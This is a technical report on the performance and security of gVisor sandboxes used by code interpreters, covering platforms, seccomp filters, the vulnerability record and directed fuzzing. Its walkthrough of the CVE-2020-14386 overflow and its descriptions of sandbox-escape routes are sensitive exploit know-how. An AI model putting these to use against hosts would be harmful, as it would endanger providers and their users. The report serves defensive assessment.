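Bogomolov ran the test on a Google Cloud n2-standard-4 virtual machine with Debian 11 and published the results as charts. Systrap with signals and shared memory was faster than ptrace, and the jump made it faster still. An earlier test by Tan and He, who work for Ant, gives figures in nanoseconds. They ran it in 2021, before Systrap existed, on a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 processor.

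| System | Time for one `getpid` call |
|---|---|
| Linux | 62 ns |
| Linux with page-table isolation | 236 ns |
| gVisor with KVM | 830 ns |
| gVisor with ptrace | 6,249 ns |

Page-table isolation defends against Meltdown, a processor flaw that lets programs read the kernel's memory, by making Linux switch page tables whenever a program enters or leaves the kernel. KVM is 13 times slower than Linux without this defence but only 3.5 times slower than Linux with it. The second comparison is fairer because a processor of that age needs the defence if it runs untrusted code.

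Tan and He traced KVM's delay to two main causes. First, gVisor changes page tables twice on each switch between the program and the Sentry, much as Linux does with page-table isolation. Second, because the Sentry is written in Go, it has to return to the main loop of the goroutine that represents the thread before it can start on a call, whereas Linux has a kernel stack ready for every thread and can start immediately. They concluded that optimization could reduce these delays but not eliminate them.

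Ptrace is slow outside gVisor too. *SysComb* (2026), which presents a different tool for filtering system calls, reports that `getpid` takes 166 nanoseconds on plain Linux and between 2,658 and 12,019 nanoseconds with several methods, including ptrace, that hand each call to a separate monitoring program.

People who look up gVisor's speed may still unknowingly find ptrace figures. gVisor's *Performance Guide* notes that most of its tests used that platform. When a user couldn't reproduce some of its results in August 2026, Koopmans replied in *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* that the guide was about six years old and predated Systrap.

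The effect of these delays depends on the number of calls. If importing a package took 10,000 system calls, interception would add about 8 milliseconds with KVM and 62 with ptrace, by Tan and He's figures, and few users would notice either delay. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second, and profiles showed them spending 2 to 3 percent of their time on the switch. Most calls also take several microseconds of work, so the delay is proportionally smaller than for `getpid`.

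### When waiting takes up a processor core

The benchmark uses only one thread, which limits what it can measure. Under Systrap, the Sentry and the stub threads often have to wait for each other. A waiting thread can sleep until the host kernel wakes it, or it can spin, which means checking the shared memory repeatedly without pausing. Spinning gives a faster response because it avoids calling the host kernel, but it uses a whole processor core. gVisor spins where it can and tries to detect when this does more harm than good.

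This detection can fail badly in the kind of work that a code interpreter does. Yhinner (2025), in *gVisor taking extremely longer time with LightGBM training*, reported a test with LightGBM, a popular machine-learning package for Python. The script trained a small model on 1,000 rows of random numbers, on an ARM server with eight cores. The times are in seconds:

| Threads | Plain Linux | gVisor with Systrap | gVisor with ptrace |
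|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.5 | 44.1 |
| 7 | 4.7 | 15.3 | 51.4 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 361.4 | 56.5 |
| 9 | 31.3 | 35.4 | 164.6 |

With eight threads on eight cores, Systrap took six minutes for a job that plain Linux finished in under six seconds. Even ptrace was more than six times as fast as Systrap. By default, LightGBM uses as many threads as there are physical cores, so a user who doesn't set the thread count gets the worst case.

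Bogomolov suggested an explanation. Eight busy threads and the spinning Sentry compete for eight cores, so one LightGBM thread barely advances and the other seven have to wait for it. The Sentry still responds to those seven quickly, so gVisor's detection classifies spinning as effective. A ninth thread adds another slow case, which is enough to make gVisor stop spinning.

Bogomolov's tests partly support this. On a different machine, switching off spinning in the Sentry cut the job's time from 44 seconds to 19 with eight threads, but increased it from 32 seconds to 48 with nine. Yhinner had also switched off spinning and seen little improvement. Bogomolov then tried to leave a core free for the Sentry by reducing the number of stub threads, but that didn't help either. So spinning is probably involved, but it may not be the whole cause.

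A provider can avoid the problem without a fix in gVisor. In Yhinner's test, the time fell to 15 seconds with seven threads, and the job was also fast when the environment variable `OMP_THREAD_LIMIT` restricted it to one thread. A code interpreter could set such a limit for every session, though this would slow programs that make good use of all the cores.

Systrap's basic design has changed little since its release. The July 2025 package documentation still describes the same signals, shared memory and jumps. Posts on gVisor's blog from April to November 2026 cover topics such as saving and restoring sandboxes and running whole Linux desktops, but none announces a new platform or a redesign of Systrap. The developers may well have made smaller improvements without posting about them.

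### Cloud virtual machine or bare metal?

gVisor's *Production guide* calls the platform the most important choice for performance. The advice depends on where gVisor runs. On bare metal, meaning a physical server with no virtual machine in between, KVM is the fastest. On a cloud virtual machine, Systrap is usually better.

If the server is itself a virtual machine, the KVM platform needs nested virtualization. It has to create a second virtual machine inside the first, and the outer hypervisor has to help with switches between guest and host. This is slow, and, as with microVMs, not every cloud machine supports it. gVisor's *Changing Platforms* also warns that nested virtualization has a history of security flaws and advises against it in production. Systrap avoids this problem because it needs only seccomp, signals and shared memory, which Linux offers on both virtual machines and physical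 servers.

gVisor's developers would prefer bare metal with KVM for best performance, but gVisor's *Platform Portability* (2020) acknowledges that bare-metal machines are expensive. For a provider with many mostly idle sessions, ordinary virtual machines with Systrap may well be cheaper overall, even if each system call takes longer. Tencent's engineers reached a similar conclusion about training AI agents. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, give as one reason for choosing gVisor that it runs inside regular virtual machines, whereas they would have needed bare-metal hosts for microVMs.

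ChatGPT's sandboxes are probably in the same position. If pncnmnp is right that they run on Azure virtual machines, Systrap would be the natural choice, though the traces from those sessions don't establish which platform OpenAI uses. GKE Sandbox customers don't choose a platform, because Google runs the service on its own custom one.

Everyone else can change the platform with one option to runsc, `--platform=kvm` or `--platform=systrap`, and keep the same container images. *Changing Platforms* shows how to install both on one machine under different names. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026), a study of leaks between sandboxes, tested both because they matter most in current use. The program deals with the same Sentry on either platform, but the two rely on different parts of the host kernel, so their security is not quite equal.

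## How much of the host kernel can hostile code still reach?

Hostile Python in a gVisor sandbox can make any system call, but the Sentry handles all of them. To attack the host kernel through system calls, the code first needs a bug that lets it take over the Sentry, then a second bug in the host kernel that it can trigger from a process with very few rights. Under gVisor's rules for security researchers, a Sentry exploit counts as a notable bug but is, by design, not enough to escape the sandbox.

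*Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020), a post on the gVisor blog, traces this design to a security principle used at Google that a system should have two layers of protection, each requiring a different kind of attack to breach.

### A second Linux, written in Go

An attack on Linux usually depends on a specific mistake in Linux's C code. The Sentry implements system calls with different code, so it is unlikely to contain the same mistake.

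The Sentry also leaves out much of Linux and, by Brewer's account, is orders of magnitude smaller. Its developers implement only features that ordinary programs commonly use and skip specialised commands for particular devices and file systems. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared gVisor with four other sandbox products on one server. They sent ten commands to the devices inside each sandbox through `ioctl`, Linux's catch-all call for controlling devices. The Sentry recognised three, while the three microVM products recognised nine.

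The Sentry is written in Go, which guards against the kinds of memory errors attackers usually exploit in a kernel. If a C program writes to the eleventh item of a ten-item list, it overwrites whatever comes next in memory, and an attacker may be able to choose what that is. Go checks the position first and stops with an error, which in the Sentry would typically crash the attacker's own sandbox. Go also frees memory automatically, which prevents most use-after-free bugs, where a program keeps using memory it has already freed. It doesn't prevent logic errors, such as a forgotten permission check.

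A kernel can't avoid raw memory addresses altogether, and Go allows them through a package called `unsafe`. gVisor's security documentation sets out three rules that limit the risk:

- Only files whose names end in `unsafe.go` may use the `unsafe` package, so reviewers know where to look.
- The Sentry may not use CGo, the mechanism by which Go programs call C code.
- The core packages may not generally import code from outside the project.

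The developers also fuzz the Sentry continuously, feeding it large amounts of semi-random input to provoke crashes, and they examine crashes from production.

The rule against CGo seems to have exceptions. gVisor's *package config* (2025), the documentation for the code that builds the Sentry's filter, lists one setting for CGo and another for a plug-in network stack, so some custom builds probably include C code. A company that has adapted gVisor heavily, as OpenAI may have done, could be running a Sentry with weaker guarantees than the standard version.

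### The cage around the Sentry

The second layer is there for the case where the first has failed. Setting up a sandbox takes root privileges, mainly for the network. Once that is finished, gVisor restarts itself and gives them up before any untrusted code runs. In Voznika's description, the Sentry then runs under these restrictions:

- A cgroup limits how much of the machine it can use.
- Empty namespaces hide the host's files and user accounts.
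- Its root directory is read-only and contains only `/proc`, where Linux presents information about processes.
- It runs as the user `nobody`, without any capabilities, the separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority.
- A seccomp filter limits its system calls and checks their arguments.

Voznika argues that an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can do much less than an ordinary program in a regular container. For example, the attacker cannot start another program on the host because the filter blocks `execve`. The Gofer, which has somewhat more access to files, also runs behind a filter (gVisor, 2019).

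Andronchik and Lokhmakov found slightly looser confinement in 2026 when they inspected a running Sentry in a default installation. The filter was active on all 30 of its threads, but the Sentry had no user namespace of its own and still held six capabilities (mask `0008001f`). Five let a process change the ownership of files or bypass their permissions, and the sixth lets it trace other processes. The Sentry probably needs the file capabilities for directfs, the mode in which it opens the container's files itself, and the tracing capability for Systrap.

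Without a separate user namespace, these powers apply on the host as well as inside the sandbox. The damage should still be limited, because the Sentry can use them only on files and processes it can reach. A provider can add the namespace by changing how it deploys gVisor. Applying an AppArmor profile to the Sentry is harder because runsc discards that setting, so the provider would have to edit gVisor's source code.

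### What the Sentry may ask of the host

The Sentry still needs the host for some things. gVisor's documentation groups them into three kinds:

| What the Sentry does | What it is for | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Talks to the Gofer over an existing connection | Getting access to the container's files, which it can then read and write | The provider can make the Gofer do all file operations |
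| Makes a limited set of host system calls | Waiting, timers, signals, copying and closing open files | Directfs adds opening files, and host networking adds creating sockets |
| Reads and writes packets on a virtual network card | The session's network traffic | Not needed with host networking or no network |

According to gVisor (2020), Netstack needs at most three different host system calls to send and receive packets, and the filter already allowed those calls or similar ones.

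An attacker who took control of the Sentry could also use whatever the Sentry has open. Voznika lists log files, a channel for commands from outside, the device file `/dev/kvm` on the KVM platform, and a socket that connects the sandbox to the network. The socket worried Voznika most. Normally Netstack builds each packet and the program supplies only the contents, but an attacker in control of the Sentry could write whole packets, including false headers. Voznika concedes that the part of the host kernel that the socket reaches is more exposed than the developers would like.

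*Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor* (Perot, 2024) describes how the Sentry builds its filter when it starts. The Sentry collects the settings that affect which system calls it will need, then writes a rule for each call. A rule can require a specific combination of argument values or allow several combinations. It can also require that the call refer to one particular open file. The Sentry translates the rules into a program of at most 4,096 instructions and loads it into the host kernel, which applies it to every later call.

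Perot measured how much time this check takes by replacing the filter with one that approves everything and then compiling Abseil, a C++ library. The build ran about 3.6 percent faster, which was roughly 15 percent of the time that gVisor added. Perot and colleagues recovered part of this time by having the filter look for the most frequent calls first, starting with `futex`. They also removed redundant instructions, which shrank the filter to less than a quarter of its former size and left room for more detailed rules within the instruction limit.

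Two gVisor sandboxes can have quite different filters, depending on settings such as the platform, host networking, raw sockets (which let a program build its own packets), directfs, performance profiling and access to graphics processors or Google's TPU chips. On the project's mailing list, Ian, a gVisor developer, told a user that no documented list of the host calls existed, partly because the set varies with the options. A data-analysis session without a GPU doesn't need most of these options, so a provider can leave them off.

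### Fewer kinds of call, but more calls

The filter has grown. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that in November 2019 the Sentry offered programs 237 system calls and could make 53 on the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found 84 in the filter of a running Sentry. Some of the growth may come from features such as directfs, but the two counts cover different versions and configurations.

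The 2026 study also recorded the host calls each sandbox made while starting Python and importing pandas and NumPy, much as a code interpreter does at the start of a session. Each sandbox did this 100 times.

| | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host calls allowed, 2020 study | All but 44 | 53, or 68 with host networking | 36 |
| Host calls allowed, 2026 study | No filter | 84 | 55 |
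| Kinds of host call made | 62 | 41 | 13 |
| Host calls made in total | 908,163 | 1,300,859 | 16,658 |

The container product in the 2026 study started its containers in a privileged mode that switches off Docker's usual filter, so it is a poor example of a container with normal settings.

gVisor made more host calls than the container did, about 13,000 for each run of the script against 9,000. This sounds bad for a design meant to keep code away from the host kernel. But many of these calls are probably the Sentry's own housekeeping, such as `futex` calls to coordinate its threads. Andronchik and Lokhmakov caution that the totals depend on where the tracing tool attaches, and they do not regard them as a security finding.

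The system calls an attacker could make matter more than the ones pandas made. In a container with Docker's default filter, hostile code can make more than 250 system calls with any arguments it likes. In gVisor, it can't make any of the 41 itself. If it takes over the Sentry, it can make the 84 in the filter, but only with arguments the rules allow. This supports gVisor's claim to a smaller attack surface than a container's. Firecracker's filter is tighter still, but it applies to the software that runs the virtual machine, and an attacker can also try to break out through the hypervisor.

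Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested 14 kernel features that had been useful in past attacks. Code inside the gVisor sandbox could reach 5 of them, compared with 7 under Firecracker and 11 in the container. For instance, the Sentry reports io_uring, a fast interface for file and network operations with a long history of serious bugs, as unavailable.

The code requests each of the five features from inside the sandbox, so the Sentry handles the request in gVisor and the guest kernel handles it in a virtual machine. The count mostly shows how much each inner kernel offers, which matters for the first layer, and doesn't mean that five routes to the host are open. The study also assumes that an operator runs untrusted code on its own machines for its own use. It didn't test whether one customer could attack another on a shared machine, which is the main worry in the spreadsheet example.

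### Where CVE-2020-14386 stops

A 2020 Linux bug, CVE-2020-14386, shows how the two layers work against a real attack. It could let code in a container gain root on the host. An employee of the security firm Palo Alto Networks discovered it while auditing Linux 5.7. The bug prompted Brewer's 2020 post, and Voznika explained the technical details the same day.

Linux can deliver packets to a program through a ring buffer in memory that the program and the kernel share. The program can ask the kernel to reserve space in front of each packet. To work out where to put a packet, the kernel adds the size of the reserved space to the length of some headers and stores the result in a 16-bit variable, which can't hold a number above 65,535.

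If the attacker chooses the reserved space so that the sum is 65,554, the variable wraps around to 18. The kernel subtracts 14 bytes for the packet's Ethernet header, which leaves 4, and then writes a 10-byte header that ends at that position. The header therefore starts 6 bytes before the memory set aside for the packet and overwrites whatever is there. The attacker can control what the kernel writes there by sending a suitable packet over the loopback interface, which connects a machine to itself.

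A program needs the capability `CAP_NET_RAW` to create this kind of socket. Docker grants this capability by default so that network tools such as `ping` work, which left many containers open to the attack.

In gVisor the attack fails at the start. Even a program that has `CAP_NET_RAW` can't create a raw socket unless the provider has enabled raw sockets with the runsc option `--net-raw`. If the provider has done that, the program's request for a ring buffer still fails, because the Sentry doesn't implement that feature. Either way, the program never reaches the faulty Linux code. The loopback packet doesn't reach the host either, because the sandbox has its own loopback interface inside the Sentry.

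Voznika then supposes that gVisor's developers had built the same feature and made the same mistake. Go's checks would probably have caught the write outside the buffer. If they hadn't, the attacker would have gained control of the Sentry, but Voznika says three of the restrictions on the Sentry would still block the attack on the host: its unprivileged user, its missing capabilities and its seccomp filter.

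The filter is probably the most important of the three. Linux requires `CAP_NET_RAW` when a program creates a packet socket, but the Sentry already has one open for its network traffic. An attacker in the Sentry could try the attack through that socket, and only the filter's rules about arguments could then stop it. Voznika doesn't discuss this variant.

An attacker who took over the Sentry could do harm even without escaping to the host. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and gVisor runs one Sentry per pod, so the attacker could reach every container in that pod. If a provider put two users' sessions in the same pod to save memory, only the Sentry would separate them.

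### 105 out of 109

One bug can't show how gVisor does in general. The project's list of serious vulnerabilities, which it calls its security record, gives a broader picture. As of August 2026, the record lists 109 vulnerabilities found since 2016 and marks 105 of them, or 96 percent, as "defended". The other four are:

| Vulnerability | Status | Would a virtual machine have prevented it, according to gVisor? |
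|---|---|---|
| A race in how runc handles symbolic links, which exposed host files | Patched | No |
| Retbleed, a processor flaw that leaks kernel memory | Needs a fix outside gVisor | No |
| Symbolic links in a malicious container image, which let GPU containers read host files | Patched | Yes |
| Access to other tenants' data on a shared Nvidia GPU | Patched | Yes |

The gVisor project compiled the list from security bulletins for Google Kubernetes Engine, so it consists of flaws that Google considered serious for users of that service, not a random sample of vulnerabilities. The flaws are in other software, mostly Linux, and the score reflects whether gVisor would have contained them. A bug in the Sentry that had nothing to do with Linux would not lower the score. The project itself also decided which entries count as defended.

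The entries also aren't independent. Ten of them concern io_uring, which the Sentry doesn't offer. Dozens more are in Linux's packet filters, traffic scheduling and other networking code, which sandboxed programs can't call because they use Netstack. Each new bug in these areas adds one to gVisor's score but only confirms again that sandboxed programs can't reach that part of Linux. A list with more bugs in the code for memory, threads and signals would be a harder test, because the Sentry uses those parts of the host constantly. GhostLock is in the thread-waiting code, but in a part that the Sentry doesn't use.

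Some entries have very little relevance to a code interpreter, because its user can already run any code inside the sandbox. One is a bug in curl, a tool for downloading files. Another is the danger that a machine-learning model saved in Python's pickle format can run code when a program loads it. gVisor doesn't stop either attack from taking over the exposed program. It can only keep the attacker inside the sandbox.

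The runc entry shows a limit to the protection from independent code. Before a container starts, runsc prepares its files on the host much as runc does. When researchers found that an attacker could exploit runc by swapping a symbolic link at the right moment, runsc needed a patch too. Both programs are written in Go, but its memory safety didn't help because the mistake was in the order of the steps. The flaw was also outside the sandbox, where neither the Sentry nor the restrictions around it could have prevented an attack.

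Even with these reservations, the record is good evidence that almost none of the listed Linux bugs that let code out of ordinary containers would have worked from inside gVisor. How hard gVisor itself is to break is a separate question that depends on the flaws researchers have found in its code.

### How much kernel code runs underneath

A 2020 study by Anjali and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured which lines of the host kernel ran under each kind of sandbox. More of the kernel ran under gVisor than under ordinary containers, which seems at first to contradict the account above.

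The researchers built Linux 5.4.13 so that a tool called lcov could count how often each line of its source code ran. They ran four tests for ten minutes each: searching for prime numbers, streaming data over a network, requesting and releasing memory, and writing files. To exclude background activity, they also measured an idle machine for ten minutes and kept only the lines that ran more often with the sandbox. gVisor used the KVM platform, and the figures combine all four tests.

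| | Kernel lines that ran | Share of 806,318 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Linux without a sandbox | 63,163 | 7.83% |
| Firecracker | 77,392 | 9.59% |
| Ordinary container | 90,595 | 11.23% |
| gVisor | 91,161 | 11.31% |

The most surprising result is that gVisor still ran about 19,000 lines in the host kernel's networking directory during the streaming test, even though Netstack is supposed to replace Linux's network code. Of those lines, 93 percent also ran under the ordinary container. The host still has to take each packet from the sandbox, check it and route it to the network card. The gVisor setup also used the same kind of virtual network bridge as Docker. Firecracker used less of this code because its packets join the host's network in a different way.

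In many cases, gVisor runs the same host kernel code as a container, but much less often. In the memory test, the container called the kernel's main function for mapping memory more than a million times, while gVisor called it 5,382 times, because the Sentry requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces and divides them up itself. One kernel function that tracks lost packets in a TCP connection ran 27,719 times under the container and never under gVisor, because Netstack does that work.

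### Lines that run and bugs that code can reach

Anjali and colleagues reasonably regard more kernel code as a sign of potentially higher risk. A filter that allows fewer calls does not help if the remaining calls reach the code that contains the bugs. A single call such as `ioctl` can reach a huge amount of code, so the number 84 alone is not a good measure of exposure.

The study ran harmless benchmarks, so it measured how much host kernel code runs in normal use, not the most that an attacker could reach. gVisor and an ordinary container are nearly equal in normal use, but hostile code can target parts of the kernel that normal work never touches. In an ordinary container, it can open unusual sockets or start io_uring, and it may reach far more kernel code than the 90,595 lines in the table. In gVisor, the same requests go to the Sentry, and most of them lead to no new host code.

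Most kernel bugs also need particular arguments or a particular order of calls. A hostile program in a container can choose both, but in gVisor the Sentry chooses them, and even an attacker who has taken over the Sentry is limited to what its filter allows. The same line of kernel code can therefore be safe or dangerous depending on whether the Sentry has been compromised, and lcov coverage doesn't show which case applies. The arguments matter for GhostLock, a bug in a rarer `futex` operation that moves waiting threads from one queue to another. The Sentry calls `futex` constantly, but only to make threads wait and to wake them, and its filter allows no other use of the call.

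Some lines are also more likely than others to contain an undiscovered bug. Code that runs all day on every Linux server has had a lot of testing through ordinary use, whereas a rarely used network protocol may have had very little. Anjali and colleagues acknowledge that their tests give only a hint about security, and they suggest measuring all the code that a program could reach from each sandbox. That would test gVisor's claim much better, but it is hard because someone would have to find the inputs that lead to each line. Their figures also date from January 2020, before directfs and Systrap existed.

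Some attacks on the kernel don't need a system call, so neither the filter nor the Sentry blocks them. gVisor's documentation gives the example of the POP SS flaw, which an attacker could exploit just by running certain processor instructions. Under Systrap, the host kernel also handles any fault that the program's instructions cause before gVisor does. Under KVM, the program depends instead on the host's virtualization code. gVisor leaves defence against these attacks to the platform and the host, so a provider has to keep patching the host kernel even if every session runs in gVisor.

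## Which vulnerabilities have been found in gVisor itself?

Public databases list nine numbered vulnerabilities in gVisor. One of them, which became public in September 2026, let an attacker run code as root on the host. None of the other eight allowed that on its own, and several had no effect outside the attacker's sandbox. But gVisor has had many more than nine flaws, because the project assigns numbers only to certain kinds of flaws.

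### The rule for CVE numbers

The numbers come from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each security flaw its own identifier. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, the project generally assigns one only if a flaw meets three conditions:

- It crosses the boundary of the sandbox.
- The attacker doesn't already control the sandbox's configuration.
- It is specific to gVisor, meaning that the same problem would not occur in another kind of sandbox.

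The project sorts flaws into ten classes, here from most to least severe:

| Class | What the attacker can do | CVE number? |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Run code on the host | Yes |
| Host leak | Read host files that the sandbox should not see | Yes |
| Exfiltration | Send data out in ways the configuration forbids | Yes |
| Lateral movement | Get into another sandbox on the same host | Yes |
| Host denial of service | Crash the host kernel | Yes |
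| Peer denial of service | Crash other sandboxes on the host | Yes |
| Internal escalation | Become root inside the sandbox | No |
| Internal read | Read what only root inside the sandbox should see | No |
| Self denial of service | Crash the attacker's own sandbox | No |
| Integrity | Corrupt data because gVisor behaves differently from Linux | In one case only |

Flaws confined to one sandbox get no CVE number by default because gVisor's main job is to keep a program from getting out. This makes sense for the spreadsheet session, where the hostile code is already running next to the sales figures and may already be root. Becoming root would gain it little, and a crash would destroy only its own session. The reasoning is weaker if the provider keeps something in the sandbox that the user's code must not touch, such as a helper program with a password for another service. A flaw that let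 the code gain privileges inside the sandbox could then do real damage and still not get a CVE number.

The condition about configuration excludes attackers who start out with too much control, such as someone who can choose which host directories the sandbox sees or change runsc's options. Hostile code in a code interpreter normally isn't excluded, whether it runs as an ordinary user or as root, and neither is someone who can supply the container image. gVisor also gets no CVE if a provider turns on host networking and an attacker then exploits a bug in Linux's network code, because the bug is in Linux and the option is meant to expose that code.

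A hosting service can have stricter rules than the gVisor project. For example, Google's managed Kubernetes service limits what customers may configure, so a way around those limits could count as a vulnerability in the service but not in gVisor.

### Nine is not the number of flaws

*Google Gvisor*, a tracker page on stack.watch, lists three vulnerabilities published in 2018, none from 2019 to 2023, one in 2024, three in 2025 and two in 2026. gVisor's security record does include a flaw from the 2019–2023 gap, a 2021 symbolic-link race that affected both runc and runsc. The race crossed the sandbox boundary, but it wasn't counted as a gVisor vulnerability because it wasn't specific to gVisor. The record also includes a flaw that gave access to other tenants' data on a shared GPU. That flaw has no CVE number, although the project rates its severity at 8.2 out of 10.

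At least three of the nine flaws have CVE numbers that the current rule would not give them by default, because their effects stay inside one sandbox or inside the restrictions around the Sentry. The rule may be newer than some of the entries, since a May 2024 version of gVisor's policy listed the classes without first stating the rule. Researchers can also request a number for a flaw that doesn't qualify by default.

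Severity scores are not a much better guide. On a scale of 0 to 10, the highest of the nine scores is 9.8, for a flaw that can't leave the sandbox, while the flaw that gives an attacker the whole host has 8.8. The tracker lists another flaw at 6.5, but AKAOMA's *CVE-2023-7258 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2024) shows that Google scored it 4.8 because it assumed a more difficult attack. The tracker's average score rose from 6.13 in 2025 to 8.65 in 2026, but the 2026 average is based on only two scores.

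### The record by date

The last column assumes that each sandbox serves a single user.

| CVE and publication date | Component | What the attacker needs | Consequence | Fix | Does it matter with one user per sandbox? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-16359, Sept. 2018 | Filter around the Sentry | Control of the Sentry | Can rename host files | Version of 23 Aug. 2018 | Yes, if the Sentry has fallen |
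| CVE-2018-19333, Nov. 2018 | Shared memory in the Sentry | Code in the sandbox | Can overwrite memory of root's processes in the sandbox | Version of 1 Nov. 2018 | Very little |
| CVE-2018-20168, Dec. 2018 | Page tables | Code in the sandbox | Crash | Version of 22 Aug. 2018 | Very little |
| CVE-2023-7258, May 2024 | Mount points in the Sentry | Root in the sandbox and permission to mount | Sandbox dies | Commit 6a112c60 | No |
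| CVE-2024-10026, Jan. 2025 | Netstack | Contact over the network | Can work out a local address and an identifier | None named in the entry | A little |
| CVE-2024-10603, Jan. 2025 | Netstack | Contact over the network | Can predict port numbers | None named in the entry | A little |
| CVE-2025-2713, March 2025 | runsc | An unprivileged account | Access to restricted files | Release 20240325.0 | Probably very little |
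| CVE-2026-96812, Sept. 2026 | Gofer | Control of the image, and a host with CUSE enabled | Root on the host | Commit 573a9e73 | Yes, if users can supply images |
| CVE-2026-95702, Oct. 2026 | File systems in the Sentry | Ordinary code in the sandbox | Control of the Sentry | Release 20260831.0 | Yes, as half of an escape |

The earliest entry, CVE-2018-16359, was a flaw in the second layer of defence. The Sentry's filter allowed `renameat`, the host call that renames files. According to Vulners' *gVisor Sentry Invalid Access Vulnerability*, the Sentry also wasn't confined to its own directory, so the call could reach ordinary host files. An attacker would have had to take over the Sentry first to use it. By 2020, when Voznika described the restrictions, the Sentry had a read-only root directory with almost nothing in it, which would make a call wrongly allowed by the filter far less useful.

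CVE-2018-19333 came from a mistake in reference counting. A kernel counts how many users a piece of memory has and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. In gVisor, a program could lower the count for some shared memory while still using that memory. The Sentry could then give the same memory to another process, perhaps one with more privileges, according to the finder's own account, justi.cz's *gvisor lpe* (2018). The finder later added a note clarifying that this was not a sandbox escape.

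Go is supposed to prevent most bugs of this type, but it only protects the Sentry's own data. The memory that the Sentry gives to programs comes from a file on the host, and the Sentry itself has to keep track of that file. If the Sentry frees part of the file too early, Go won't detect the error.

The third flaw from 2018, CVE-2018-20168, was in how gVisor managed multi-level page tables. gVisor reused a table at a different level while the processor still had old information about it cached, and a crafted program could use this to cause a crash. The flaw probably affected only the KVM platform, where the Sentry maintains these tables itself.

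### Minor flaws in 2024 and 2025

CVE-2023-7258 was another reference-counting mistake, in the Sentry's records of mounted file systems. According to Vulners, the cause was a missing check on mounts that the Sentry had already marked as unmounted. Someone with root in the sandbox and permission to mount file systems could kill the sandbox, which in a code interpreter amounts to ending their own session.

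The two Netstack flaws both involve numbers that outsiders should not be able to guess. CVE-2024-10026 resulted from a weak hashing algorithm and secrets that were too small. A remote attacker could work out the sandbox's local IP address and an identifier that stays the same until the next restart, which might help with tracking. CVE-2024-10603 made some of the port numbers that Netstack chooses for outgoing connections predictable, which makes it easier for outsiders to forge packets that appear to belong to someone else's connection. A separate sandbox for each user doesn't help against either flaw, because the attacker is on the network, but neither flaw lets anyone run code or read the spreadsheet.

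CVE-2025-2713 is harder to judge. OSV's *CVE-2025-2713* (2025) reports that unprivileged users could access restricted files because a process kept root-like permissions until it first created another process. It isn't clear whether the files belong to the container or the host. The container is more likely, because the severity score treats the damage as confined to one security domain, which would be odd for a sandbox escape. If so, the flaw gives code file access that a code interpreter may already allow by running it as root.

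Another database's entry, also titled *CVE-2025-2713* (2025), lists 20240325.0 as the first fixed release and reports no known exploitation. gVisor names releases by date, so the fix came out a year before the CVE. A provider that waits for CVE notices before updating runsc could have run the vulnerable version for that year.

### A full escape through the Gofer

CVE-2026-96812 is the only one of the nine that by itself lets code run on the host. It involves CUSE, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program act as a device driver. Programs reach CUSE through a special device file, which a container image can include. When a program in the sandbox opened this file, gVisor passed the request to the host's real CUSE device. From there, an attacker could run code as root on the host.

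In the published description, the attacker could bypass both layers of gVisor's defence through the Gofer, without taking over the Sentry. The runc race and the GPU flaw involving malicious images were also in code that handles a container's files from the host side. Based on these three cases, that code deserves at least as much scrutiny as the Sentry.

For a code interpreter, the risk depends on who controls the image. If the provider builds it and users can only upload data and run Python, the condition in the CVE entry isn't met. A service that runs customers' own images is much more exposed. An attacker who gains root on the host can access every session there, even if each runs in a separate sandbox. Providers should install the fix in any case, and they can also disable CUSE on their hosts, since few servers are likely to need it.

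One week after this CVE appeared, Perot and Chen wrote that gVisor's security was "empirically-equivalent" to that of virtual machines. They based the claim on the project's security record, which mostly covers attacks on Linux and other software. One escape in eight years doesn't refute the claim, particularly since virtual machines have had escapes too, but a fair comparison would have to include gVisor's own flaws.

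### A way into the Sentry

The most recent entry, CVE-2026-95702, is the more worrying of the two 2026 flaws for an ordinary code interpreter, because an attacker needs only standard container privileges. The attacker could use a file system that exists only inside the sandbox to make the Sentry free the same memory twice, and then run their own code in the Sentry. The attack worked on all platforms. Like CVE-2018-19333, the flaw involved memory that the Sentry manages itself rather than through Go.

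The second layer still confines an attacker who gets this far, so the project would not call this an escape. But the attacker would then need only one suitable bug in the host kernel to get out.

The release of 31 August 2026 included the fix, more than five weeks before the CVE. A provider still on an older release should assume that hostile code can take over the Sentry.

### Aiming a fuzzer at chosen code

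Researchers also look for flaws in the Sentry by fuzzing. The standard tool for fuzzing kernels is syzkaller, which runs semi-random sequences of system calls, then keeps and varies the ones that reach new code. It works well for broad searches but is less useful for checking whether a particular patch works, or whether a bug in public gVisor also exists in a company's modified copy.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with engineers at Ant to build G-Fuzz, a fuzzer for gVisor. The user picks a place in gVisor's code, and G-Fuzz tries to find system calls that reach it.

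G-Fuzz first works backwards from the target to find all the functions that could call it, directly or indirectly. It then measures how many steps each piece of that code is from the target. For four of six targets that the researchers examined, less than 0.2 percent of gVisor's functions could lead to the target. Because G-Fuzz ignores the rest, this stage takes about 97 seconds. AFLGo, an earlier directed fuzzer, took 19 hours on average, partly because its code was inefficient.

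Next, G-Fuzz guesses which system calls are relevant. It has eight rules for this, based on the structure of gVisor's code. If the target handles a certain type of network packet, for example, G-Fuzz concentrates on sending packets of that type. The guesses can be wrong, so it relies on them less as time passes. The probability of using a guessed call after time *t*, in a run of total length *T*, is

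*p* = 0.9 − 0.8 × *t*/*T*

so it starts at 90 percent and ends at 10. G-Fuzz also learns which guesses are good. Each call has a weight of one, plus the number of times it has appeared in sequences that got closer to the target, and G-Fuzz picks calls in proportion to their weights. With four guessed calls, each starts with a 25 percent chance. If one of them then appears in six successful sequences and the others in none, its chance rises to 70 percent.

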